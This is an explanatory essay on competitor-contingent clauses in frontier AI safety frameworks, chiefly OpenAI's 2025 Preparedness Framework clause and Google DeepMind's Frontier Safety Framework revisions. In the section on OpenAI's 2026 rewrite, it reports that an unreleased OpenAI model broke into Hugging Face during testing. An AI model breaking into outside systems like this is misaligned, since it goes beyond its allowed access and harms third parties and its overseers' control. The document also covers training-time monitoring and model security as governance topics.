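# Competitor-contingent clauses in frontier AI safety frameworks

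## What safety frameworks promise and why rivals enter into them

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests its most advanced models for and which safeguards it will apply if a model has them. Some frameworks also contain competitor-contingent clauses, which make the developer's own safeguards or delays depend on what other developers do. For example, OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it may lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published related language.

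The frameworks cover severe harms and few everyday ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour by the models.

### Thresholds and the if-then form

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model that calls for stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. For models that reach this threshold, Anthropic promises automatic filters on dangerous requests, controls on the trusted users it exempts from the filters, a continuing search for ways around the filters, and security controls. The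 security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model and undo its training to refuse dangerous requests.

The promise takes an "if-then" form. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, summarizes it: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the mitigations are not ready, the developer delays deployment, development or both until they are.

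The primer works through one case in detail. The "if" is a model that can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance (say, more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. That person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise in the subject. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot do both must not deploy the model, or even keep it, until it can. In practice, this probably means the developer stops developing more capable models once the warning signs appear.

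Nobody can run an experiment in which novices try to build and release a weapon. Developers therefore rely on easier tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry, and can leave a buffer so that safeguards are due when a model nears the threshold, before it has clearly crossed it.

Delay is the part of the promise that hurts a company most, because a pause gives its competitors time, whereas it can keep selling a model while it pays for better filters and security. Not every framework includes a commitment to pause. The December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve published frameworks. All twelve included safeguards on deployment, but only nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development. In the March 2025 edition,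 METR noted that there was no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk.

### From one policy to twelve

METR, then called ARC Evals, worked out the idea for safety frameworks with outside advisers in early 2023, according to the talk *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (2025). Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. A week later, in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR argued for such policies in general and asked developers to name the capabilities they could not yet handle safely and to be prepared to pause if their protections fell behind. METR added that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation.

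The first version of Anthropic's framework had the full if-then structure. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recounts that Anthropic defined capability levels, attached required protections to each, and committed to pause if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. The Seoul text also includes a pause. In the extreme case, a signatory commits not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risk below its own thresholds.

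METR counted twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. In late 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six Seoul signatories with no framework, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine leading developers and was published in July, found that four had no framework: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai. A company that commits to a framework therefore competes with some companies that have none and with others whose thresholds and safeguards differ from its own.

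### What happens when only one developer holds back

When METR proposed these policies in 2023, it warned that they could fail, or even increase risk, if cautious developers slow down while incautious ones "move forward as fast as they can." The Carnegie Endowment primer raises the same worry about regulation, since rules that bind only some developers could disadvantage the responsible ones in a global race. It adds that nearly every method of reducing AI risk has this weakness.

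Anthropic calls restraint in AI development a collective action problem, in which each developer would be better off if all held back but none gains by holding back alone. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build safety measures while others kept training and deploying without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

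This argument combines three claims that need different evidence. A careful developer almost certainly bears a cost, because a product it holds back earns nothing. The danger remains only if a rival's model can do the same harm and lacks the safeguards. The world becomes less safe only if, in addition, the careful developer's presence at the frontier does some good that its absence would undo. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in the last claim, but METR, which has no frontier model to sell, also thought that a careful developer might have to continue in some scenarios.

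### Absolute and marginal risk

The claim that the danger remains depends on the distinction between absolute and marginal risk. Absolute risk is the whole risk a developer's model poses, whatever other models exist. Marginal risk is the risk the model adds to that already posed by other models and tools, which form the baseline.

Suppose 30 people a year injure themselves with fireworks from one shop, and that if it stopped selling them, 27 of those people would buy the same fireworks from other shops in town and injure themselves anyway. The shop's absolute risk is 30 injuries a year and its marginal risk is 3. If the other shops then stop selling fireworks, the marginal risk rises to 30, even though this shop has not changed what it sells or to whom.

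Suppose the town has ten such shops and 300 injuries a year. Each shop can truthfully put its marginal contribution at 3 injuries, because it counts the other nine as part of the baseline. These contributions add up to only 30, yet there would be no injuries if all ten shops stopped selling. Marginal risk is the right measure of what one seller's decision changes while the others carry on as before, but it is a poor guide to the harm they cause together.

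Anthropic describes its own policy change in these terms. It writes that its earlier policy committed it to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whether or not other developers did the same. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promises not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. This is a unilateral commitment, one that a developer makes regardless of what its rivals do. A model can fail that standard while adding very little marginal risk, and the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the risk reports in the 2026 policy as partly a way to be candid about such cases. The choice of baseline can also affect a framework's thresholds, when a developer measures a model's danger against what rivals' models already offer.

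### The parts of a clause

Most competitor-contingent clauses are short, and their effect depends heavily on what they leave out. Seven parts determine how such a clause works. The table lists these parts alongside two samples of wording, one that METR offered to developers in 2023 and one from the Carnegie Endowment primer.

| Part | What it settles | METR's sample | Carnegie Endowment's sample |
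|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event that brings the clause into force | Other developers' continued scaling poses unacceptably high risk | A developer outside the commitments is close to building more capable models |
| Proof required | How sure the company must be, and on what evidence | The company's own belief, once it has exhausted other ways of preventing the risk, including intensive advocacy for regulation | None stated |
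| Who decides | The person or body that declares the trigger met | The company | The company |
| What may change | The safeguards or delays that the clause affects | The company may go on scaling up its models | The company may stop adhering to its commitments |
| Floor | The level below which safeguards may not fall | Rigorous testing continues, protective measures stay a priority, and the company keeps working with authorities on limits for all | None stated |
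| Disclosure | Whom the company must tell, and what | Employees, the board and state authorities, that it is invoking the clause and that its scaling is no longer safe | None stated |
| Way back | When the old level of safeguards returns | None stated | None stated |

The blanks in the last column are weak grounds for criticizing the primer, which offers a single sentence as an illustration and refers readers to METR for fuller language. But the two samples address the same worry and would bind a company very differently. Under the primer's wording, a company could drop all its commitments at once without telling anyone. Under METR's, it would have to tell its own staff and the authorities that its models pose an immediate catastrophic risk. Few executives would admit that lightly, so the disclosure requirement discourages companies from using the clause as well as providing information.

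Neither sample requires the company to restore what it gave up if the careless rival later adopts good safeguards or falls behind. An exception meant for an emergency could therefore become the ordinary rule.

### Relaxing, matching and leading

Competitor-contingent clauses can either loosen or tighten a company's safeguards. A relaxing clause, such as OpenAI's from 2025, lets a company that starts from a strict rule weaken its safeguards when a rival is less careful. A matching clause requires a company that starts from a lower level to strengthen its safeguards when rivals are more careful. Anthropic's 2026 policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, and it commits the company to staying in line with those recommendations where it "can be confident" that other relevant developers are doing the same.

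A relaxing clause, which lets a company loosen its safeguards if rivals are lax, can look equivalent to a matching clause, which commits it to stricter safeguards if rivals adopt them. Under either one, the company is strict among strict rivals and laxer among lax ones. The two differ when nobody knows what a rival is doing, which will often be the case. The Future of Life Institute, for example, does not try to grade what companies spend on securing their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. If a relaxing clause requires real proof of a rival's carelessness, the strict rule stays in force until the company has that proof. Under a matching clause, the weaker rule stays in force until the company is confident enough about its rivals for the stricter duty to begin. A high standard of proof therefore makes a relaxing clause safer but makes a matching clause less likely to take effect.

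Some promises hold only while the company leads. Anthropic's 2026 policy makes its promise to delay depend partly on its lead. The reasoning is that a developer well ahead of the field can stop for some months and still be in front, while one in the middle of the pack cannot. In its simplest form, such a promise depends only on the rival's position, so it would lapse even if the company catching up had excellent safeguards. A drafter can set conditions on both the rival's position and its care, as the Carnegie Endowment sample does by requiring that the rival be close to overtaking and outside the commitments.

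### What it takes for a promise to be credible

A promise is credible when outsiders have reason to expect the company to keep it even when doing so hurts the company. METR wrote in 2023 that adopting a safety framework should ideally be "a strong and reliable signal" of how a developer would react to danger. Credibility is different from strictness, since outsiders may rightly believe a modest promise but doubt a strict one.

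A developer whose models are all far below its thresholds keeps its promise to pause by doing nothing, so its compliance is weak evidence that it would pause under pressure. Its behavior is more informative when a model has crossed a threshold, the safeguards are late and a competitor is about to release a model.

Anyone judging a framework has to consider how easily the company could replace it, as well as what the current text permits. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the 2026 revision whose writer does not speak for Anthropic, concedes that earlier versions easily gave the impression that the company had bound itself irrevocably. The post points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always included a warning that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions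 of the policy since 2023, five of them from 2026.

Companies' record on earlier pledges gives some reason for doubt. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026, mostly from public documents, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them citing competitor-contingent conditions. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cited a study that found AI companies had fulfilled older voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on measures such as watermarking, which marks content as AI-made, and worst on securing model weights. Weight security probably costs more than watermarking, and outsiders can see much less of it.

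## OpenAI's 2025 clause on rivals without comparable safeguards

OpenAI published its relaxing clause on 15 April 2025 with the second version of its safety framework. The clause appears as a bullet point in the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and as a longer paragraph on marginal risk in the framework itself, *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Both wordings let OpenAI lower its safeguards when another developer has a dangerous model with weaker safeguards, but only if OpenAI confirms that the situation is real, publicly acknowledges the adjustment, finds that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

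### The two wordings

High and Critical, which appear in the framework's wording, are OpenAI's two capability thresholds.

| Part | Announcement | Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Another frontier developer releases a "high-risk system" without comparable safeguards | Another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability, without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to |
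| Proof required | Rigorous confirmation that "the risk landscape has actually changed" | Rigorous confirmation that "such a scenario has occurred" |
| Limit on added risk | No meaningful increase in the overall risk of severe harm | The same |
| Who decides | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| What may change | OpenAI's requirements | The level of safeguards OpenAI requires in the capability area concerned |
| Floor | Safeguards "at a level more protective" | Safeguards more protective than the other developer's |
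| Disclosure | Public acknowledgement of the adjustment | Public acknowledgement, plus information to validate the claim of being more protective |
| Way back | None stated | None stated |

In the announcement, OpenAI does not say what its safeguards must be more protective than. It probably means the rival's safeguards, since in the framework it wrote "more protective than the other AI developer". It added there that the aim is to avoid a race to the bottom, and that it will share information to support the comparison. The announcement contains no commitment to share evidence, and the one in the framework covers only the comparison. OpenAI does not promise to publish its grounds for thinking that the rival's model is dangerous, or that the overall risk would hardly rise, and it does not specify who would receive the information it does share.

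The framework's trigger is broader than the announcement's because it includes systems that a rival has developed but not released. Such a system can be dangerous if thieves can copy its weights, but outsiders will seldom know how well the rival protects them. The announcement's standard of proof is slightly stricter, because OpenAI has to confirm that the risk has changed, while under the framework it only has to confirm that the rival acted as described. The announcement summarizes the framework, so the framework's wording presumably prevails where the two conflict.

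The requirement that OpenAI's safeguards stay "more protective than the other AI developer" sets only a relative minimum. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests and a rival's stop 10, OpenAI's could drop to 11 and still meet this requirement. The condition on overall risk would have to prevent a drop that large.

If two developers adopt this clause and agree on how to measure safeguards, the ranking keeps them from repeatedly undercutting each other. The stricter one may relax only until it is just above the laxer one, and the laxer one may not relax at all because it is not more protective than its rival. Safeguards would sink to about the level of the laxest developer and stop there, and that level could be very low, since several leading developers have no framework at all. But real developers would not agree on the measure. If one had better filters and the other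 had better security for its weights, each could sincerely call the other less protective and relax.

### High and Critical capability

The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It sets thresholds in three fields.

| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, so that they can create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis of a threat without human intervention |
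| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and builds working exploits without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, or produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

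These definitions give the announcement's loose phrase "high-risk system" a fairly definite meaning. In its list of changes, OpenAI refers to a system that it "would assess as having High or Critical capability", so a rival's model counts if OpenAI judges that it crosses OpenAI's thresholds. The biological threshold uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and OpenAI's "net new" test for choosing which harms to track likewise uses a world without frontier AI. A rival's release therefore cannot by itself bring an OpenAI model back under the High threshold in biology, and can affect only the safeguards that OpenAI then requires.

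For a High model, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and suitable security during development. For a Critical model, it also requires sufficient safeguards during development. Until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level, OpenAI is to "halt further development". It lists this halt among its safeguard guidelines, so on a literal reading the clause could loosen the halt too.

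Goldman and Kahn (2025) read the clause similarly in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, a Fortune report, writing that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Their summary leaves out the four conditions and the rival's lack of comparable safeguards. But the clause does cover Critical systems, and OpenAI set no extra condition for them.

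### Who would decide

Neither wording specifies who makes the decision, so OpenAI's general rules would apply. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, reviews the evidence on a model, recommends what to do, and reviews proposed changes to the framework. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. This person can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster", and appoints its chair and its members, who serve one year at a time.

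The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, but only the board can reverse them, and it does not have to approve an adjustment in advance. OpenAI does not have to consult an outside body either, though the Safety Advisory Group may ask independent experts for their opinion. The head of OpenAI would therefore decide whether a competitor's lack of comparable safeguards justifies weakening OpenAI's own.

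Under OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk*, the Safety Advisory Group may still review determinations about safeguards, and the board committee may still oversee them. Confirming the clause's conditions would also take specialists in assessing catastrophic risks from models, and it is less clear who they would be. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed these risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

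### A hypothetical use

Suppose a rival releases a model that can coach a novice through making a known biological weapon and has no misuse filters. Suppose also that OpenAI has a similarly capable model whose filters often block legitimate biologists, and that OpenAI would like to loosen them.

OpenAI would start by testing whether the rival's model has High capability. Its current biological tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release. It runs automated tests and can add deeper studies, such as laboratory trials or attempts by human experts to extract dangerous help. OpenAI normally runs these tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses. It can't make such a version of a rival's closed model, though the missing filters would make testing easier. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a clear positive result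 would be good evidence of High capability, but a negative one wouldn't rule it out.

Showing that the rival lacks "comparable" safeguards would be harder, because a missing filter would not prove it. OpenAI accepts three kinds of argument that its own models are protected against misuse: users cannot get dangerous help from the model, monitoring catches them before they do unacceptable harm, or only trustworthy people have access. One of these can be enough for a given route to harm, so a rival that used no filters but sold only to vetted laboratories might meet OpenAI's standard.

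OpenAI could check some of a rival's safeguards from outside. It could open ordinary accounts, send the requests a terrorist might send, and record whether and how soon the rival closed the accounts. OpenAI lists similar exercises as ways of testing its own safeguards. If the rival had published its model's weights, OpenAI could be nearly certain that the safeguards were not comparable, since anyone could run the model without monitoring. If the model were closed, OpenAI could not tell from outside whether the rival has human investigators or how well it protects the weights. It would need documents or cooperation from the rival, which a careless company has little reason to provide.

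OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that it increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". If OpenAI usually doesn't know this, the requirement for rigorous confirmation is a real obstacle to using the clause, at least when the rival's model is closed.

The effect on overall risk depends on how many people would use the rival's model anyway. Suppose 100 people a year would seek this kind of help from an AI model, and 60 of them would find and use the rival's. OpenAI's filters still deny help to the other 40, so removing the filters could increase the number who get help by as much as two thirds. If 98 of the 100 would have used the rival's model, the increase is at most two people. A company with far more users than its careless rival would probably struggle to meet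 the condition on overall risk honestly.

The estimate also depends on how the two models compare, because High capability is a range and OpenAI's model could help attackers much more than the rival's even though both are in it. The rival might also add filters a week later, or a government might force it to withdraw its model, and OpenAI's loosened model could then become the main source of help. OpenAI's records of blocked requests would give it some idea of how many of its own users seek such help, but it has no such records for other companies' users. OpenAI also does not define a "meaningful" increase. Two additional capable attackers a year may be a small share of the total but still an unacceptable number when one attack could kill thousands.

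The public acknowledgement would take little effort, because OpenAI has to disclose only that it is making an adjustment. It does not have to name the rival or describe which safeguards it is weakening. OpenAI could reasonably withhold the name, since announcing that a certain model helps with biological weapons would direct attackers to it. But withholding the name would also remove most of the pressure on the rival to improve.

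OpenAI could easily remain more protective than a company with no misuse filters, even after reducing its own safeguards. For example, it could stop having people review suspicious accounts but keep training its model to refuse dangerous requests. To validate its claim that it is still more protective, it could send the same dangerous requests to its own model and the rival's, then publish how often each one helped. The results would be useful evidence about refusals, but not about monitoring or security. OpenAI's framework also reserves the right to redact or summarize what the company publishes about test results and safeguards, to protect intellectual property or safety, so the public version might contain little detail.

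Suppose that after three months the rival installs filters as good as OpenAI's original ones. OpenAI does not state when its original requirements return, but it promises to "keep" its safeguards above the other developer's. If that promise still applies after the adjustment, OpenAI would have to strengthen its safeguards as the rival improves. If the rival withdraws its model instead, OpenAI would have no rival safeguards to exceed, and the weaker requirements could remain. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year. It could restore the original requirements then, but the review would not oblige it to.

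### Relaxing without the clause

OpenAI may be able to take a rival's weak safeguards into account without using the clause. Before any launch the framework covers, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. Among other things, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", for which it reviews other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and "any public evidence" of their safeguards. This review has none of the clause's protections, so OpenAI does not have to rigorously confirm anything, acknowledge a change or keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

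OpenAI does not say whether a higher baseline should make the judgement stricter or more lenient. But it writes in the paragraph on marginal risk that a rival's careless release could limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards reduce risk. This suggests that safeguards are less useful when the baseline is higher, and that the group may then accept weaker ones.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, made a related complaint. It called the 2025 text clearly better than the old one, but objected that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, "so the PF [Preparedness Framework] isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI gives long lists of possible safeguards and ways to test them, but describes them as illustrations and warns readers not to treat them as a checklist for any launch.

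This is a more serious weakness than the clause's vague wording. The clause governs departures from OpenAI's normal requirements, and outsiders can recognize a departure only if they know what the normal requirement was. If OpenAI went from three layers of monitoring to two, it could present the change as an ordinary judgement that two were sufficient, without having to call it an adjustment because of a rival.

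### OpenAI's reasons and the critics

OpenAI justified the clause with the argument from marginal risk. In its list of changes, it also said it wants to maintain responsible safeguards and reinforce "responsible practices across the industry" if another company releases a dangerous system.

OpenAI did not explain how weakening its own safeguards would reinforce anyone else's. The best explanation is probably that a company that skips safeguards hopes to gain an advantage over careful competitors, and the advantage shrinks if they may follow. If OpenAI also had to announce that it was following, the careless company would attract unwelcome attention. This argument works only if developers agree on what is dangerous, and it is much stronger if OpenAI names the company, which the clause does not require. It also assumes that the careless company cares about gaining an advantage over OpenAI,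 but a company that is far behind and only wants to attract users might not.

Most of the public criticism in April 2025 was broader than this. Goldman and Kahn asked experts about the new framework, and quoted only the clause's opening sentence, as it appeared in the announcement. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told them that "the race to the bottom is speeding up" and accused the companies of openly racing to build uncontrollable AI. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, also thought the clause pointed to a coming race to the bottom. He took it to mean that nothing OpenAI promises about safety is "carved in stone", and argued that competitive pressure really governs its decisions.

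In the quoted remarks, neither Tegmark nor Marcus discussed the four conditions. Tegmark's warning applies better to the short wording than to the framework, which requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share evidence that they are. Marcus's point also applies to the framework, because OpenAI can interpret every condition itself and can rewrite the document.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He cited a different change, the end of required safety tests for fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular use). He was still "overall happy" to see an update, which he noted nobody had strictly required of OpenAI. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, found it useful that companies share their thinking on risk,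 but worried about changing standards and concluded that voluntary commitments "only go so far".

According to Goldman and Kahn, several experts praised OpenAI for publishing the framework and for its clearer risk categories. An anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the company's decision to stop testing models for persuasiveness. None of this praise concerned the clause, which nobody quoted in the article defends.

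### The Charter's promise to stop and assist

OpenAI had made a very different promise about rivals in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles. It said it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start assisting it if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human work) before OpenAI did.

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to assist a careful rival that is ahead, which would mean giving up the race. The 2025 clause applies when a rival is careless, and using it would make OpenAI's own products cheaper or easier to sell. The two are consistent, but both rely on OpenAI to judge how careful the rival is. Finding a rival careless would suit OpenAI's commercial interest, since it would remove the duty to assist and might also permit OpenAI to relax its own safeguards.

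In November 2026 OpenAI's *Safety* news page still linked to the Charter. That suggests OpenAI has not formally withdrawn it, though the link doesn't prove that the promise still stands as made in 2018. OpenAI's more recent language differs from that promise. In its November statement on human control, OpenAI wrote that developers must keep competing, commercially and nationally, while working together on common standards for superintelligence. It favoured an industry in which many companies can succeed, and did not mention assisting a rival that reaches superintelligence first.

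### The 2026 rewrite

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework on legal requirements but still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Pressure to change the Preparedness Framework came on 7 August, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, one of its upcoming models.

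On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dates to 2023. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) attributed the rewrite to the finding about Astra and to an incident during testing in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

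In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework, which is less definite than "rewriting" it. The changes would unify its new safeguards across training and deployment and reflect future models' capabilities. The post set no date and did not mention rivals or the clause. The changes OpenAI had already made all tightened its safeguards. They included stronger isolation of research systems from the internet and closer monitoring of models during training. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

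In the 2025 text, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as the company's first Critical model. OpenAI released the model two days later with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions. The link to the Preparedness Framework in *Path to Astra* still leads to the April 2025 announcement. *Path to Astra* also has a section on the safeguards that Critical capabilities require, so OpenAI may have specified there what the framework required before development could continue. Even so, it seems that OpenAI did not update the framework first, as it had expected to.

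OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by mid-November 2026. The nine latest entries on its safety page, dated from 7 October to 9 November, did not include one. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices", referring to structured arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue. That framework could be part of the promised rewrite or a separate document.

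The clause therefore seems to stand in its April 2025 wording, and it is unknown whether it will survive the rewrite. OpenAI is not known to have invoked it, and the company's pauses in 2026 went in the opposite direction. Open use of the clause would be easy to notice because OpenAI would have to acknowledge it publicly. But if the Safety Advisory Group accepted weaker safeguards because rivals had raised the baseline, OpenAI would have no duty to announce it.

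## Google DeepMind's wording on industry-wide adoption

Google DeepMind has never published a clause as detailed as OpenAI's. In February 2025 it wrote that Google's adoption of its own safety framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protocols. In September 2025 it deleted that sentence but added rules that let Google consider other companies' weak safeguards when deciding whether its own are good enough. Those rules remain in the April 2026 edition.

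### From version 1.0 to version 3.1

The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 17 May 2024, has no condition about rivals. Google defined capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, and set out a range of safeguards for models that reach them. If a model came close to a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Google "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests. In the announcement, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) conceded that stronger safeguards might slow innovation and make capabilities less widely available, but they did not suggest that the right balance depended on competitors.

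Version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 4 February 2025, added a paragraph about the rest of the industry. Google called the safety of frontier AI "a global public good" and wrote that certain safeguards lose much of their social value unless developers apply them broadly. It described these safeguards as "recommendations for the industry collectively". It said that its own use of them would protect society only if all relevant organizations provided similar protection, and that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

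The argument for that condition concerns "certain mitigations", but the condition covers all the protocols in the framework, including the tests for dangerous capabilities. A rival's failure to test its models would be a poor reason for Google to stop testing, since Google needs the results to know how dangerous its own models are.

Google removed both the condition and the phrase about recommendations in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), on 22 September. It wrote instead that the safeguards are "most effective when adopted by industry as a whole", and kept the point that they protect society only if everyone relevant provides similar protection. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from 17 April, changes only the spelling of "organizations" in this paragraph, to the American form. In *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous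 AI*, Rijo (2026) reviewed the six changes that Google logged for version 3.1, none of which concerns this paragraph. He reported on 23 September 2026 that version 3.1 was still the newest edition.

Google's language on pausing became weaker over the same period. Version 1.0 used the words "would put on hold", version 2.0 described a response plan that "may involve" a hold, and version 3.0 has no such sentence. But Google strengthened a related rule. Version 2.0 required an internal body to approve the safety case (a structured argument that the risks are acceptably low) before general public release of a model that had reached a threshold. Version 3.0 extended this requirement to external deployments generally, and to large internal ones when the model can speed up AI research. Google still has to hold back a model that fails the review, but it no longer says plainly that it might stop developing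 one.

### Where rivals still count

Versions 3.0 and 3.1 no longer contain the general condition, but they do contain more specific ones. One, which version 2.0 lacked, applies when a model reaches a threshold for misuse. Google then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable partly by looking at the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models. Google says that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the marginal risk of releasing its own is probably low.

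Google does not list this comparison among the factors for deploying models that can speed up or automate AI research. The difference makes sense because a criminal whom Google's Gemini refuses can turn to a less careful company's model, but another company's poorly controlled model does not make Google's easier to control.

Google can consider rivals' security when deciding how well to protect model weights at both kinds of threshold. It recommends a security level for each threshold, using a scale from the research institute RAND on which higher levels should stop more capable attackers. Under the rules added in version 3.0, Google can accept security below the recommended level if it judges that security adequate, for example because it matches or exceeds the security "applied to other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles". Google does not specify which other models, so if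 four rivals had strong security and one had weak security, it could use the weak one as its comparison. Like OpenAI, Google would have trouble checking how well a rival protects its weights.

Google can also lower the recommended security level itself, and version 3.0 changed the example of when it might do so. The example in version 2.0 was a model no more capable than widely available ones that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". In that case, experience with other models would have shown that the capability was less dangerous than Google had feared. The example in version 3.0 is a model no more capable than publicly available ones with weaker security, because the marginal benefit of higher security would then be limited. Google could therefore lower the level because of other companies' weaker security, even if the capability is as dangerous as it had feared.

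Version 3.1 tightened these rules slightly. Google had introduced its grounds for accepting a risk with "if, for example", which left room for unlisted grounds, and it shortened this to "if". It also raised the recommended security for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation from level 2 to "2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. But Google kept the comparison with other companies' security, and it still considers its recommendations "of limited social utility" unless the entire field applies them.

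### Why one company's security may achieve little

Google's reason for all these passages is clearest in the case of stolen weights. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which accompanied version 2.0, calls security a "collective-action problem" because any one developer's measures lose much of their social value if the rest of the field does not apply them. A thief needs only one sufficiently capable model, from any developer.

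Suppose six companies have equally capable models, and a well-organized group of thieves has a 40 percent chance of stealing each one. If the group tries all six and the attempts are independent, it has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one. If one company spends heavily on security and cuts the chance of theft from its own servers to 5 percent, the group's overall chance falls only to 93 percent. If all six did the same, it would fall to 26 percent.

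The company that acts alone pays the full cost of good security for a gain of less than three percentage points. If one of the other five had published its weights, the group could get the capability without stealing anything, and the careful company's spending would not prevent that. Strong security also slows a company's own researchers, so Google would understandably want others to adopt it too.

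The argument depends on the models being interchangeable, so it is much weaker for a company that is well ahead. Suppose the other five companies need a year to match the careful company's model. During that year thieves can get the capability from only one place, so better security there cuts their chance of getting it from 40 percent to 5 percent, whatever the other five do. The delay would also give defenders time to prepare automated cyber defence and other adaptations, which Google expects to reduce the harm from a stolen model that is good at cyberattacks.

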